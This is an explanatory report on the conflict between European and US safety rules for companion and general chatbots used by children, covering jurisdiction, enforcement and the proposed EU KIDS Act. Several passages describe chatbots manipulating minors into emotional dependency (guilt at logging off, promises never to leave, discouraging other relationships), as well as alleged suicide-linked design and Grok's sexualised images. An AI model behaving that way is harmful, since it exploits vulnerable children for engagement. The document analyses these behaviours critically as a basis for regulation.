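# Who sets the safety rules for chatbots used by children: the conflict between Europe and the United States

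## What is the conflict about, and how can one country's law bind a chatbot made in another?

Children in Europe mostly talk to chatbots that American companies build. Some of these are companion chatbots, designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations. Others are general conversational chatbots such as ChatGPT, which a child may start using for homework and continue using for company. The European Union, the United Kingdom, the US federal government and individual US states are all writing safety rules for both kinds, and the rules differ. The conflict is partly about what protects a child and partly about who gets to decide, since European rules for these products in practice apply mostly to American companies. The US government has threatened tariffs in response to earlier European technology rules.

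The companion chatbot Replika, from the San Francisco company Luka, was an early test. Luka said that it excluded minors, but it did not check anyone's age, so at the start of 2023 a thirteen-year-old in Italy could open an account and set up a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka cut off access from the country. In June the Garante offered to let Luka resume processing on six conditions, which its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) sets out. One was an age gate on every registration page. Another was a "cooling-off period", which Luka designed as a 24-hour lockout tied to the account and the browser, to stop a child who had just been turned away from trying again with an earlier year of birth.

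The Garante fined Luka in April 2025. In *AI*, a press notice published the following month, it put the fine at €5 million and added that Luka's age checks still had several defects. An appeal was pending. Even within Europe, Luka and the regulator could disagree about whose case it was. Luka had told the Garante that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands. Under the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company with a main establishment in one member state deals chiefly with that state's regulator, so this argument could have moved the case to the Dutch regulator. It did not, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lists the matter as a national case in *AI*, its summary of the decision.

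Other authorities can claim a say over the same child. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and enforces some of them itself against the largest companies. National data authorities such as the Garante and France's CNIL enforce the GDPR. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, the UK's 2023 law on harmful online content. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices and enforces the federal law on children's privacy. Under FTC guidance, that law also covers foreign children whose data an American company collects. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the fifty states, sue companies under state law. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) has no child-protection role, but it negotiates trade agreements and runs investigations under Section 301,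 the trade-law provision that lets the government respond to foreign practices with tariffs.

The dispute over chatbots grew out of one over social media. In July 2026 an expert panel advising the Commission recommended an EU-wide minimum age for social media and wanted restrictions to cover AI companions too. *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban* (Schaefer, 2026) quotes Commission President Ursula von der Leyen as saying, "In Europe, whoever develops the product is responsible for its safety." It also quotes Arthur Leichthammer, a trade-policy researcher in Berlin, who thought that any new restriction on the American digital giants could derail the Turnberry agreement, the fragile EU–US trade deal of 2025. Two months later the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that the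 act covers the design of the relationship between chatbot and user as well as harmful outputs. American critics of such rules object on constitutional as well as commercial grounds, because the First Amendment bars their own government from abridging speech.

### How many children use these chatbots

The widest survey comes from EU Kids Online (2026), a research network that has studied children's internet use since 2006. Between April and November 2025 its members surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 European countries. On average 72% had used generative AI in the past month, ranging from 45% of nine- and ten-year-olds to 86% of those aged 15 and 16. Schoolwork was the main use. About a third had used it to write essays or stories for school, and about a third to summarise or explain a text, while 15% had talked to it about their worries (3% in Ireland, 24% in Italy). The Czech figure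 of 100% in every age group looks wrong, but leaving it out lowers the average by only about two points.

The network also interviewed 244 teenagers who used generative AI at least occasionally. The four services they commonly used were all American. ChatGPT was by far the most used, and the others were Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Snapchat's chatbot, My AI.

Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) reports a higher figure for intimate use, from a survey for CNIL and a French insurer of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. About 51% found it easy to raise mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37% for a psychologist and 61% for a parent. The "nearly half" result conflicts less with the 15% figure than it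 seems to, because many of the people in the CNIL survey were adults, "personal matters" is a broader category than worries, and EU Kids Online asked only about the past month.

The most detailed numbers for younger children come from France. YouGov surveyed 970 children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents of children in that age range for the think tank interface in the last week of June 2026. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports the results. Galissaire works at interface and has argued for stricter design rules, though that does not make the numbers wrong. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% reported using general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents' answers. Of the users in that age group, 14% said they confided in it. If the sample was spread evenly by age, it included about 280 children aged 11 or 12, so that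 14% represents fewer than 40 children.

The analytics company Gallup, working with a laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital, ran the largest of the companionship surveys, an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. More than half of that age range is legally adult, so the 33% doesn't measure companion use among children alone.

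These surveys give legislators good evidence that many children are exposed to chatbots, including children below the companies' own age limits, but no estimate of how many are harmed. In the French survey, 50% of regular users of AI companions reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers. In Gallup's, the people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. Both sets of researchers warn against inferring a cause from these patterns. Unhappy teenagers may seek out chatbots, chatbots may make them unhappier, or something else, such as trouble at home, may drive both. A survey that asks each person once cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would have to follow the same children for a year or more, or give some of them a changed product and compare the results.

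Those age limits do little by themselves. Galissaire notes that 16% of French 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI companions, although the terms of most of these services restrict access for under-13s. This explains the interest in age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age. Software can estimate age from a face or from the way someone writes. A payment card is indirect evidence of adulthood, and Luka proposed to rely on one for a paid "romantic" version of Replika. Checking an identity document is the most reliable method, but it involves collecting the most data, from adults as well as children. A date of birth that the user types in proves almost nothing, and the Online Safety Act does not accept it as age verification. Stronger checks can also be evaded. As many as 85% of young people in Australia got round the country's ban on social media for under-16s, according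 to a 2026 study that Schaefer mentions.

### Making a rule is easier than enforcing it

Lawyers separate a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. The classic statement of this distinction is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, about a collision on the high seas between a French and a Turkish ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice left states fairly free to apply their laws to events abroad, but held that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without permission. Italy can therefore apply its law to Luka, but it cannot send officials to San Francisco to collect a fine. American courts will not readily enforce the fine either. The model statute under which many US states recognise foreign money judgments excludes fines and penalties.

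Fining a foreign company may not change its conduct. Clearview AI, a New York company, built a face-recognition database from photographs on the public web. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview had no office in the EU and maintained that the GDPR did not apply to it. According to the Dutch authority, the company did not change what it was doing.

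Regulators have other ways to reach foreign companies, and the first is through a local subsidiary. OpenAI serves EU users through an Irish company, and Google and Meta also run their European services from Dublin. A subsidiary has staff, bank accounts and contracts within reach of a local court. Some EU laws give regulators a more limited form of this access by requiring foreign companies to appoint a legal representative in the EU, though a company that ignores the law can ignore this requirement too.

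European and British laws set the maximum fine as a share of worldwide revenue, so a company cannot lower it by booking its sales elsewhere. But fines work mainly on companies that want to keep doing business in those markets. OpenAI plainly does, while a two-person companion app with a handful of European subscribers may not.

A country can block a service even if the company pays nothing. In Replika's case the order was formally about data, and Luka itself switched off the service. After a similar order from the Garante in spring 2023, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks, then brought it back with a privacy notice and an age question for Italian users. If a company refuses, a state can turn to the businesses that connect it to its users. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers and app stores to cut off a service, and payment and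 advertising companies to stop dealing with it. Users can get round a block by internet providers with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

App stores are a convenient target for regulators because two American companies, Apple and Google, run the main ones and have a great deal to lose in Europe. In June 2025, Berlin's data commissioner reported the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek's app to both companies as illegal content. DeepSeek had declined to withdraw the app from Germany and had no office there that she could fine.

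The harshest measure is to hold executives personally liable. In Britain, senior managers can face up to two years in prison if their company defies certain Ofcom decisions about children's safety. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris in August 2024. They were investigating crimes committed on the service and did not need a special statute to arrest him. The Dutch authority also said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally responsible. Executives can avoid arrest by staying out of Europe, but few at large companies can plan on never travelling there.

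### What ties a foreign chatbot to a local law

Every law in the table has extraterritorial reach: it applies to companies based elsewhere. The test is some connection to people inside the territory, not nationality or server location, and each law defines that connection differently.

| Law | What brings a foreign company under it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 3 | Offering goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU, or monitoring their behaviour there | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
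| Digital Services Act (DSA), Articles 2 and 3 | A "substantial connection" to the EU: an establishment there, a significant number of users relative to population, or activities aimed at a member state | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 2 | Putting an AI system or model on the EU market, or producing output that people use in the EU | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
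| Online Safety Act, section 4 | "Links with the United Kingdom": a significant number of UK users, the UK as a target market, or a material risk of significant harm to people there | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | Making a companion chatbot available to a user in the state | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, in private lawsuits |

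The differences in the middle column hardly matter for ChatGPT or Gemini, because both have millions of users in all of these places and their makers sell subscriptions there. They matter for a small companion app that takes payment in dollars, advertises only in its home country and happens to attract some teenagers in Manchester or Milan.

The GDPR's first test might not cover such an app, because the preamble says that being accessible from the EU does not by itself count as offering a service there. Regulators look for signs such as a local language or currency. The second test, monitoring behaviour, could still cover the app if it builds a profile of each user. British law goes further and covers any service of the kind the Act regulates if it is accessible from the UK and poses a material risk of significant harm to people there, however few they are and whatever the company intended.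 The Californian test is the simplest, because one user in the state is enough. American laws usually work this way, and California's binds a French company serving Californians as much as it binds OpenAI.

American states face limits of their own. A state court can hear a case against an outside company only if the company has sufficient contacts with the state, and the Constitution restricts state laws that burden trade with the rest of the country. The second limit weakened in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, nearly all of which are raised in other states. The justices ruled that the law's effects on farmers elsewhere were not enough to strike it down. The ruling makes it harder for a chatbot company to challenge California's rules merely because they affect how it operates in other states.

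Besides requiring a connection to the territory, each law applies only to certain kinds of service. The DSA covers intermediary services such as platforms and search engines. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with one another, search services and publishers of pornography. A company clearly within either law's geographical reach can still argue that its chatbot is not a service the law covers.

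### How far may one order reach?

If the law does apply and a regulator wins, the company must make changes. Three disputes have shaped whether those changes apply only to users in one country or to everyone.

The first began in Paris in 2000. The anti-racism league LICRA and the Union of Jewish Students of France sued Yahoo because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia for sale on its American auction site. Displaying such items is a crime in France but lawful in the United States. Yahoo argued that it could not tell which users were French. The court asked three experts, who estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and close to 90% if it also asked people where they were. In November the judge gave Yahoo three months to keep French users out of the auctions or pay 100,000 francs for each day of delay.

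Yahoo went to court in California, where a federal judge held in 2001 that American courts could not enforce the order consistently with the First Amendment. An appeals court threw out Yahoo's case in 2006 by six votes to five, but the majority did not agree on a reason. Three judges thought they had no power over the French organisations, and three thought the dispute was not ripe for decision. The ruling therefore did not settle whether an American court must ever enforce a foreign order restricting speech. This mattered less in practice because Yahoo had already banned most Nazi items from its auctions worldwide in January 2001, though it insisted that the French order was not the reason, and LICRA never tried to collect the money.

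*Google v. CNIL* was about search results. Europeans can ask a search engine to drop certain links that come up under their name. Google did so on its European sites, such as google.fr, but not on google.com. CNIL demanded removal everywhere and fined Google €100,000 in 2016. In September 2019, the EU's Court of Justice sided largely with Google, ruling that EU law required removal across the member states but not worldwide. The law also required measures that prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through another version of the site. The court added that EU law did not forbid a national authority from ordering global removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

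Nine days later, the same court ruled on worldwide removal orders in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook*. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, wanted Facebook to take down a user's post that called her, among other things, a corrupt oaf. Austrian courts had found the post defamatory. The Court of Justice held that EU law did not stop a national court from ordering Facebook to remove the post, and others with equivalent wording, worldwide, as long as the order complied with international law. The judges did not say what international law permits. Together, the two 2019 rulings make Europe-wide removal the default for search results and leave national courts and authorities to decide whether to order removal worldwide.

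These cases apply imperfectly to chatbots, and the difference probably makes the conflict less intense. Anyone can view an auction listing or a defamatory post online, so a French or Austrian claimant has a reason to want it removed worldwide. A chatbot writes each answer for one user, so an order to stop simulating romance with children in Italy can be limited to accounts there. Luka offered something close to that when it promised to end sexual conversations for users in Italy. The Italian regulator gains little by extending the order to users in Texas.

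Duties that apply before release are harder to confine to one country. If a regulator requires safety by design, meaning that a company must build its product to reduce foreseeable harm, the company may have to change the underlying model. Companies commonly run one model for many countries. They can add stricter instructions and filters for European teenagers, but if they retrain the model to discourage emotional dependence, the change will also reach users in Texas without any court order.

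## What do the EU and the UK require of chatbots used by children?

Most European rules written with children's chatbots in mind are still proposals. A European Parliament briefing (2026) noted in May that the EU has no law specific to AI companions. The AI Act, the DSA and the GDPR may still apply to them, and the Italian orders against Replika and ChatGPT relied on the GDPR. The other rules concern the product's design more than the data it collects, and only some of them are binding so far.

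| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | No harmful manipulation, and no harmful exploitation of a user's age |
| AI Act, Article 50 | In force since August 2026 | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| DSA duties on very large search engines | ChatGPT must comply by the end of December 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to minors |
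| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed in September 2026 | No design likely to make minors emotionally dependent, and no default memory of their earlier conversations |
| Online Safety Act | In force, with a gap for standalone chatbots | Protect children from harmful content, where the Act applies |
| UK age gate for sexual features | Government plan | Keep children away from features built for explicit interaction |

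### What the AI Act already forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act bans a short list of practices. A company may not use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it.

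Those conditions are hard to meet for a companion chatbot. Suppose one tells a fourteen-year-old that it will be sad if she logs off, and she stays for another twenty minutes. A regulator could probably show that the message changed her behaviour, but twenty minutes isn't significant harm. The case would be much stronger if the chatbot persuaded her not to tell her parents that she was hurting herself. The Commission's guidelines on Article 5 give a similarly clear-cut example, a toy that rewards children for taking on increasingly risky physical challenges. Dependency that builds up over months is hard to bring under the article.

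The disclosure duty in Article 50 is easier to apply but probably does less to protect children. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Under the preamble, companies should take account of children's age if the product is also intended for children. But a teenager who opens ChatGPT already knows it is AI, and people became attached to Replika even though Luka openly sold it as an artificial friend.

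The Act also imposes duties on the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, argues in Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* that these duties cover the most commercially successful chatbots and require their makers to assess risks to public mental health. His Dutch Green colleague Kim van Sparrentak was more doubtful. Even on Benifei's reading, the duty applies to the model's maker, so a small companion app that uses a model from OpenAI or Google does not have the same obligation.

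The Act's longer list of duties for "high-risk" systems does not apply to companion chatbots either, because they are not on the high-risk list. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* records the completion of the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that postponed those duties. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a review of the whole body of law by the European consumer organisation BEUC, lists manipulation and dependency among the gaps.

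### How ChatGPT became a search engine

Article 28 of the DSA requires online platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them, but it exempts micro and small enterprises. The article is vaguely worded, so in July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) gives examples of the recommended measures, such as making minors' accounts private by default and turning off features that encourage excessive use. The guidelines also cover safeguards on certain AI features, according to the European Commission's (2026) reply to Parliament. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets Article 28.

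For years it was unclear whether any of these rules applied to standalone chatbots. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores material supplied by its users and spreads it to the public. Snapchat does this, so the guidelines can apply to its built-in chatbot, My AI. But ChatGPT mostly writes an answer and shows it to one person. MLex's *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* described such products as in a grey area under both the DSA and the Online Safety Act.

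The Commission avoided this problem by classifying ChatGPT as a search engine. The DSA defines search engines as services that take a query on any subject and search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT gained web search in late 2024. A search engine qualifies as "very large" if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI declared about 120 million for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, but the Commission still took until 31 August 2026 to designate it as a very large online search engine. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reported that the declared figure had by then risen to 159.1 million. The Commission also designated Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large platforms that day, and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts the new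 total of designated services at 28. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply.

OpenAI's main new duty is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, as the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) explains. Article 34 of the DSA requires an assessment every year and before OpenAI launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The listed risks include harm to minors and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires OpenAI to take reasonable measures against the risks, which can include age verification and parental controls. OpenAI must also pay for an independent audit each year, keep a public archive of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data.

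Giving researchers access to data could be especially useful for children. With proper safeguards, usage records over many months would be better evidence than another one-off survey on whether chatbots make children lonelier.

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, but Article 28, the DSA's main article on children, covers only online platforms. It therefore doesn't apply to the chatbot that European teenagers use most, unless some part of ChatGPT, such as a directory where users publish their own versions, counts as a platform in its own right. The same limit applies to the article's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. This matters more since OpenAI decided in January 2026 to put advertising in ChatGPT.

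It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the search-engine duties cover. A sixteen-year-old who tells ChatGPT about a breakup isn't searching for anything. But the Commission designated ChatGPT rather than its search function, which suggests that OpenAI must assess the risks of that conversation too, though OpenAI could argue otherwise. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission to settle many of the open questions through its supervision over the following months.

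The Commission's record with social media suggests what it might look for in chatbots. Galissaire notes its preliminary finding against TikTok over addictive design, which covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system, none of which is illegal content. A chatbot that ends every answer with a question to keep the child talking would be a natural next target. A companion app falls outside this tier if it doesn't search the web or if it has fewer than 45 million users in the EU.

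### What the EU KIDS Act would require

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, numbered COM(2026) 681, on 17 September 2026. The name is short for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy". As a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state, without national laws to implement it.

Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* why the Commission chose to regulate design. Member states have traditionally been responsible for protecting young people from unsuitable media, because this involves cultural judgements about content. Regulating default settings, notifications and reward schemes requires fewer such judgements. By concentrating on these features, the Commission could rely on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market.

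The proposal covers seven kinds of service, including AI companions and general conversational chatbots. Most of its definitions come from the DMA, but the two for chatbots are new, and Roeingh finds their boundaries hard to predict. He thinks the distinction between the two kinds of chatbot has little legal importance because both have the same duties. Whether a chatbot fits either definition matters more, because one that fits neither has none of those duties. Non-profit encyclopaedias, educational and scientific repositories, open-source platforms and public services are exempt.

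According to Dreyer, the regulation would apply to a company anywhere in the world as soon as people in the EU can access its service. This test is broader than the GDPR's or the DSA's, and it would cover even a small companion app that makes no effort to attract Europeans.

Article 14 contains the main duties for chatbots that minors can access. Companies must avoid features and behaviours that simulate a personal relationship in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They may not, by default, reuse information from a minor's earlier interactions, except where safety requires it. They must assess the risks before release and, unless they are micro or small enterprises, keep monitoring them afterwards. Parents would control access for children under 13.

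The article also limits how other services promote a chatbot. A social network, video-sharing service or game may not switch one on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and opting out must be easy. For minors, the proposal would rule out what Snapchat did in 2023, when it introduced My AI to all its users and pinned the chatbot to the top of their chat lists.

These duties would affect adults too. Galissaire explains that the design rules apply by default unless the company has used age assurance to establish that the user is over 18. OpenAI would therefore have to treat a forty-year-old who refuses an age check as a minor and turn off the memory feature for him. Companies would have a strong commercial reason to ask every chatbot user to prove their age, so the EU KIDS Act does not need to require it.

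Existing authorities would enforce the rules, under the DSA for social media, video and gaming platforms and under the AI Act for chatbots. The Commission's AI Office would probably oversee companies that make both the model and the chatbot, as OpenAI and Google do. A national authority would more likely handle an app built on someone else's model. The Commission would then oversee ChatGPT under two laws, with different procedures, for what may be the same feature.

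The maximum fine for chatbots is less clear. IO+'s *Meta, OpenAI face crackdown under new EU Kids Act* (2026) put it at 6% of revenue, but this was an AI-written article published before the launch. That figure matches the DSA's maximum, while the AI Act's is 3% for most breaches other than banned practices. Enforcing the chatbot rules through the AI Act could therefore mean a lower maximum than for social media.

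The public could comment on the proposed EU KIDS Act until 26 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. The Commission would then summarise the responses for Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Both must agree on a text before it becomes law. The DSA took about sixteen months from proposal to political agreement. At the same pace, agreement on the EU KIDS Act would come in January 2028, and companies would then have more time before the duties applied.

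### Why social media gets an age limit and chatbots do not

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would set age limits of 13 and 15 for social networks and video-sharing services. Children under 13 could not have their own account, but parents could give them restricted access to video services designed for young children. For children aged 13 and 14, a parent could set up a "mini account" with approval of new contacts and a limit of one hour a day, which parents could lower but not raise. From 15, teenagers could open an account without permission and would keep the design protections until 18. The proposal presents the limit of 15 as a way to replace diverging national rules with a single age.

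Chatbots have no equivalent limit. Galissaire calls the approach "notably different" and asks whether it matches how children use these products. A thirteen-year-old would need a parent, a restricted account and a daily time limit to post videos, but could talk to a companion chatbot for five hours if its design complied with Article 14.

The Commission seems to have considered going further. Days before the launch, TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* relayed a Reuters report of a draft that would also have restricted chatbots and games for under-15s. One reason to leave out an age limit is that European children use generative AI mainly for schoolwork, and a limit of 15 would take ChatGPT away from most pupils in lower secondary school. That argument is much weaker for dedicated companion apps, which few children use for schoolwork.

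The European Parliament (2025) had asked for something stricter in a resolution it adopted that November by 483 votes to 92. The resolution called for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, but would let children aged 13 to 16 use them with parental consent. Parliament's official summary also lists companionship chatbots among the AI tools that need urgent action.

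The resolution had no legal force, and the Commission departed from it, lowering the age for social media by one year and dropping the minimum age for companions. Members can restore that minimum when they amend the proposal, and somebody will probably try, since the resolution passed by a large majority only a year ago.

### When does attachment become dependency?

Article 14 allows chatbots to be kind. Roeingh stresses that it targets design choices that turn companionship into dependency, not companionship itself. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described it more broadly, saying that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, as Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports. A company that followed her description would remove far more than the article requires.

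Roeingh's example shows why a line is hard to draw. A companion chatbot brings up the loneliness that a child mentioned the day before, adds that it has missed talking, and promises never to leave. If the child complains that nobody understands, it suggests another chat. Each message looks harmless, so a filter that checks answers one at a time would pass them all. But over several months, the child may come to rely on the chatbot instead of other people.

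The word "likely" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the risk for one user or across all users. If a design makes 2% of its teenage users dependent, any one teenager is unlikely to become dependent. But if a million teenagers use the product, thousands almost certainly will, and the expected number is 20,000. The company would prefer the first reading and a regulator the second. Parliament and the Council could and should settle this with one sentence, because otherwise the first big case will be about the meaning of "likely" instead of the harm to children.

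Companies would also have to judge the risk before release, when no child has used the product for long enough to become dependent. Few ethics committees would approve a proper trial, which would expose a group of children to a suspect design for months. A company could instead run its chatbot with simulated teenagers over hundreds of simulated days and count how often the chatbot objected to a goodbye or discouraged the user from seeing friends. This would measure behaviour that plausibly causes dependency, rather than dependency itself.

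Article 9, the rule for social media and video services, names specific designs, including autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks and notifications meant to draw minors back. Legislators could give Article 14 a similar list, and that may be good enough. The list could include behaviors Roeingh describes, such as acting hurt when a child logs off, claiming that nobody could take the chatbot's place or discouraging the child from spending time with other people. A company can test for all of these, and a regulator can check the results. The list would miss subtler problems, including steady warmth and constant agreement, which affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently.

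Roeingh sees another gap in Article 14 because it does not expressly address training, although the way companies train language models can make them agreeable and humanlike. The gap may be smaller than he suggests, since Article 14 covers the system's behaviour whatever its cause. If a model keeps telling teenagers that it loves them, the company must stop it, whether by retraining the model or by adding instructions and filters.

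### Memory is a risk and a safeguard

The limit on memory looks more precise, but it also has difficulties. The Commission's reason, given in the preamble, is that persistent memory lets a system collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. Memory is also a large part of what makes a chatbot feel like a friend, because a companion that recalls a favourite song and yesterday's argument seems to know the user.

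But a child may mention suicidal thoughts one night and return the next morning with a homework question. A chatbot with no memory would lack the most important fact about the conversation. The article's safety exception allows for this case.

To use the exception, a company's software must analyse what minors say to find the relevant conversations and keep at least some of what they said, which is much of what the rule is supposed to prevent. A company could store only a warning flag and discard the conversation. This would protect privacy better, but the flag wouldn't record whether the child had a plan, had spoken to a parent or was quoting a song. If the company interprets the exception broadly, almost anything about a child's mood could count as relevant to safety. A workable rule would probably let the system use the stored information to offer help or alert someone, but not to personalise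 small talk.

Companies will also need to know what counts as an earlier interaction. Many chatbots let a user keep a single conversation open for months and can draw on everything already in it. A rule that stops memory between conversations would do little to protect a teenager who never starts a new one. The phrase "by default" also raises the question of who can switch memory back on. If minors can do so in the settings, many will, and companies have an incentive to make the switch easy to find. If only parents can, teenagers with the least attentive parents will get the least protection. Keeping memory off would also make chatbots less useful for some purposes, such as mathematics help, because the chatbot would not remember from week to week which kind of equation a pupil keeps getting wrong.

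### Where the Digital Fairness Act would come in

The Commission also planned a consumer-protection law for late 2026, the Digital Fairness Act, which would protect adults as well as minors. Galissaire expects it to address many of the same design practices as the EU KIDS Act, so a single feature could become subject to a third or fourth set of rules.

The most useful thing the law could add for chatbots might be rules on advertising, which Goutbeek (2026), an AI fellow at the European Policy Centre in Brussels, wants it to cover. More than 100 million Europeans use ChatGPT, and a significant share rely on it for emotional support or relationship advice. Goutbeek argues that advertising gives chatbot companies the same incentives that made social media worse, and that users and regulators find the risks of chatbots harder to see.

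His argument points to a weakness in Article 14. A company that earns more from each extra hour of conversation loses revenue if it follows a rule against dependency, so regulators have to keep catching new versions of the same behaviour. Limits on how companies make money from emotional conversations would weaken the incentive to encourage dependency. But a rule that covered only advertising would leave much of the companion market unchanged, because subscription businesses also profit from attachment. Replika, for example, charged for its "romantic" version.

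### Britain's separate route

These EU laws do not protect children in Britain. The Online Safety Act does, but Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and services where people share content with one another. Ofcom explained how the Act applies to chatbots in an open letter in November 2024, after users of one service had created chatbots that imitated two dead British teenagers. The Act covers a chatbot that one user makes and others can talk to, because it counts as user-generated content. It also covers chatbots that search several websites and chatbots that can generate pornography.

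A companion that talks to one person, doesn't search the web and avoids pornography falls outside all three categories. A child therefore has more legal protection from a character that a stranger designed than from one that the company designed, even if the two behave identically. Since July 2025, services that the Act covers have had to protect children from content such as pornography and the promotion of suicide or self-harm, in many cases with effective age checks.

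The gap became a political problem in January 2026, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced sexualised images of real people. In February the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers, and it sought the powers through bills already before Parliament. That would close only part of the gap. The duties may well cover a chatbot that encourages suicide, which is a crime in Britain, but they would not cover one that makes a lonely twelve-year-old feel guilty for going to bed, because that is legal.

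The UK government also held a consultation on digital wellbeing in early 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. It then announced a ban on social media for under-16s. LaCasse notes in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that this is a higher age than the EU proposes. For chatbots, the government chose a narrower measure, an age gate for "intimate functionality". This would cover features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction".

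Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* points out that nobody has yet defined the term, and reports the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's criticism that the plan targets content instead of design. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini might escape the age gate because their makers did not build them for sex, although people use them for companionship and to create personal companions. The article argues that sexual content was never the main source of harm. It cites lawsuits in which families allege that ChatGPT's design contributed to suicides, claims that don't depend on any explicit conversation.

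An advantage of the plan is that a company can tell whether it has built an erotic role-play mode, whereas no one can yet tell whether a chatbot creates emotional dependency. The disadvantage is that the plan would cover fewer chatbots than Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act. An app that sells explicit role-play would need to check ages under the plan, but a general chatbot might not, even if a thirteen-year-old asks it to be her boyfriend. Article 14 would apply to both.

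## What does the United States require of chatbots used by children?

No federal law deals specifically with children's chatbots, and the binding rules come mainly from the states. Congress is considering several bills, the FTC applies older laws on privacy and deception, and courts hear claims from families who say a chatbot harmed their child. The United States relies much more on lawsuits than Europe does, where enforcement is mostly through regulators and fines. As a result, a company may not learn exactly what American law requires until a jury decides.

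### California and the states that followed

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with exceptions for products such as customer-service bots. Because this definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than what its maker intended, the law probably covers ChatGPT as well as Replika.

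If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must disclose that it is AI. The company must also have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, the company must report each year how many referrals it made. That number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in distress or if the software gets better at detecting distress.

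When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the child that the chatbot is AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. The law does not forbid designs that encourage attachment. A companion chatbot can tell a fourteen-year-old that it missed her, as long as the reminder appears on time. Article 14 of the proposed EU KIDS Act might prohibit such a message.

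A company that never asks about age can often say it did not know a user was a child. Another California law, AB 1043, should make that harder from January 2027. It requires operating systems and app stores to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device, and to pass an age range to apps that request it. A company whose app receives the age range then counts as knowing it.

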